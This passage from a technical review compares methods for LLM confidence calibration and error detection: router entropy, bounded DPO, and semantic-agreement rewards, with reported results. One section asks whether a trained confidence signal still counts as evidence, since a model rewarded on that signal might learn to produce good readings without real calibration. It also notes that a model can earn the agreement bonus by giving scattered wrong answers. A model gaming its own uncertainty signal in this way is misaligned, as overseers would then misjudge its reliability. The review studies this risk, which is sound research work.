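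For two of the question sets, the models answered each question once with reference evidence in the prompt and once without, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognizing whether evidence was present. But InnerExpert also scored between 0.83 and 0.97 on the three sets without evidence.

Routing signals do not depend directly on the temperature the server applies to the output, but they have their own confounders. Developers commonly train routers to share work evenly among experts, which can spread out expert use for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Router entropy did somewhat better than chance on one model and was reversed on the other, so a rule developed for one model may fail on the next. InnerExpert also makes generation take about three times as long, mostly because of extracting the signals.

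### Limiting how far DPO can raise confidence

Training changes address the cause of overconfidence instead of looking for traces of it afterwards. Standard DPO keeps rewarding a larger gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, however large it already is. Huang and colleagues add a ceiling:

L = −ln σ(min(βΔ, M_max)), where M_max = M₀ exp(−γ H_ref / ln V)

Here Δ is again the gap that training has opened between the two answers, H_ref is the reference model's entropy at the first token of the answer, and V is the vocabulary size. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling, the pair no longer affects the weights.

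The ceiling is lower where the reference model was less certain. With M₀ = 3.8, γ = 1 and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 when H_ref is zero and 2.6 when H_ref is 4 nats. Under DPO, this means training on a pair stops when the model's implied probability that people prefer the chosen answer reaches 98% in the first case and 93% in the second.

The main experiment trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 pairs of answers and counted confident errors using the same 22,267 factual questions and 0.95 cut-off as before.

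| Passes over the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, standard / bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% / 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% / 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% / 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% / 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% compares bounded DPO with standard DPO after the eighth pass, when standard DPO had already damaged the model. By then, bounded DPO had removed only 3.5% of the 1,615 confident errors present before any of this training. It therefore mainly protects against overtraining, and a developer who makes a single pass would gain little. It didn't prevent all the damage, since expected calibration error still rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

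The ceiling's effect varied on other models. On a Llama 3.1 model, it reduced confident errors from 132 to 94 (29%) after two passes. It made no useful difference on Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO did not cause runaway confidence. The ceiling should add little computation because DPO already runs the reference model on every pair.

Among answers scoring at least 0.95, entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.615 after standard DPO and 0.781 after bounded DPO. The AUROC for agreement between sampled answers rose from 0.508 to 0.658. This suggests that the ceiling preserves some of the ranking that a monitor needs and that standard DPO destroys. But the two models have different sets of answers above the threshold, so part of the difference may come from which answers were included.

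### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A confidence ceiling and an adaptive entropy bonus both limit confidence whether or not it is justified. Other methods use known answers to train the model to distinguish justified from unjustified confidence.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the probability that its answer is wrong. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how much their meanings varied, using an entropy that is zero for identical answers and ln K for K unrelated ones. They fitted a curve that converts this entropy into a probability of error, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating a number close to that probability.

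On trivia questions like those used in training, expected calibration error fell from 42% to 7.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On grade-school maths problems, which were not used in training, calibration error fell from 32% to 3.2%, but AUROC reached only 0.67. For the maths problems, the stated probabilities were about right on average but often did not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

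The method takes little compute to use because the model writes one short assessment instead of several extra answers. But it shares sampling's main weakness. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, that question gets the same target as any other with consistent answers. The fitted curve can assign all of these questions a realistic average risk, but it can't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones.

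In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a training reward to change the model's answers. The model gives eight answers to each question. A right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus based on the share of the other answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus, based on the share that disagree with it. Each bonus is that share multiplied by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

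Suppose three of eight answers are right and the other five repeat one mistake. Each right answer agrees with two of the other seven and gets a bonus of 0.29. Each wrong answer disagrees with the three right ones and gets 0.43. If the five wrong answers were all different, each would get the full bonus of 1. Training therefore concentrates right answers and scatters wrong ones, which is the pattern semantic entropy depends on.

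They trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, then tested them on new questions from that set and on three other question sets. The table gives averages over all four sets, with confidence computed from the semantic entropy of 16 answers.

| Model | Before training (ECE, AUROC) | Reward for correctness only | With the agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.108, 0.834 |
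| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.111, 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.743 | 0.206, 0.748 | 0.130, 0.805 |

The higher AUROCs show that training improved the ranking of questions. Average accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with training that rewarded correctness alone.

Training with the agreement bonus alone reduced accuracy on HotpotQA to about 3%, because a model can earn the bonus by giving eight different wrong answers. The combined reward has the same flaw when right answers are rare. At the final weight of 1.2, a single right answer among seven different wrong ones earns 1 point, while each wrong one earns 1.2.

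Running the monitor also takes a lot of compute. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and in the main tests a language model judged whether the answers in each pair matched. Comparing the answers' words instead avoids those language model calls and barely affects calibration, but it lowers average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06.

### Does a trained signal still count as evidence?

Once training rewards a confidence signal, a good reading may show only that the model has learned to produce good readings. Confidence could then predict correctness on questions like those in training but not on others, with no visible change in the signal.

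An improvement in calibration can be misleading when training rewards confidence without checking correctness. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had models generate ten lines of reasoning per question and rewarded the lines that led to the most confident answers. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's calibration error fell from 16.1% to 5.1% with PPO but rose to 18.8% with DPO.

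Gemma 2 was already right on 97% of these questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of the original 16 points of calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. Making the model more confident would therefore reduce the error even if its confidence became no better at identifying mistakes. On harder maths problems from GSM8K, the same training with PPO left Gemma's calibration error almost unchanged (12.2% before and 12.5% after).

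Jenane and colleagues found that a trained signal can fail outside its training domain. When they trained a second version of their model directly on whether each answer was right, its calibration error was 15.7% on trivia but 33.3% on maths, slightly worse than before training. The version trained on entropy-based targets did not have this problem, although both versions ranked the maths answers about equally well.

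Yu and colleagues offer the best evidence against the objection. They measured confidence with four estimators that were not used in training, and their model beat both the original and the correctness-only version in 23 of 24 comparisons. The improvement also held on the three question sets outside training. But all four estimators rely on similarity among the same sampled answers, which is what the training rewarded. A probe or a separately trained model would be a more independent check.

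Keeping the trained signal apart from the answers also helps. Jenane and colleagues train an add-on that developers can switch on after the model has answered, so the answer distribution stays the same. A monitor can still compute the original entropy and compare it with the stated uncertainty.

### Wrong answers are not novel inputs

Most of these experiments measured how well a signal detects wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues came closest to testing both problems together. They trained InnerExpert on questions about events in 2024 and 2025, then tested it on 365 questions from the first half of 2026. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.928 for OLMoE and 0.938 for Gemma. The detector therefore kept working on new events, but the experiment didn't test whether it could tell new questions from old ones.

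The tests on other question sets by Yu and colleagues and by Jenane and colleagues have the same limit, because trivia and grade-school maths are familiar material for current language models even if a particular training run did not include them. A limited search found no experiment that measured whether bounded DPO or a calibration reward helps entropy separate novel prompts from familiar ones.

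Signals from inside the network also can't detect what the network doesn't represent. The CoinRun agent's features did not appear to represent the coin, so a probe or distance computed from them would probably have missed the coin's new position. An ensemble might have failed too, since separately trained agents would have agreed with one another if they had all learned to run to the right.

Calibration rewards may leave a similar gap because they apply only to training questions with known answers, so they do not directly control how the model responds to an unfamiliar prompt. Its wrong answers to that prompt might vary between samples, as they did in training, or it might give the same confident answer every time.
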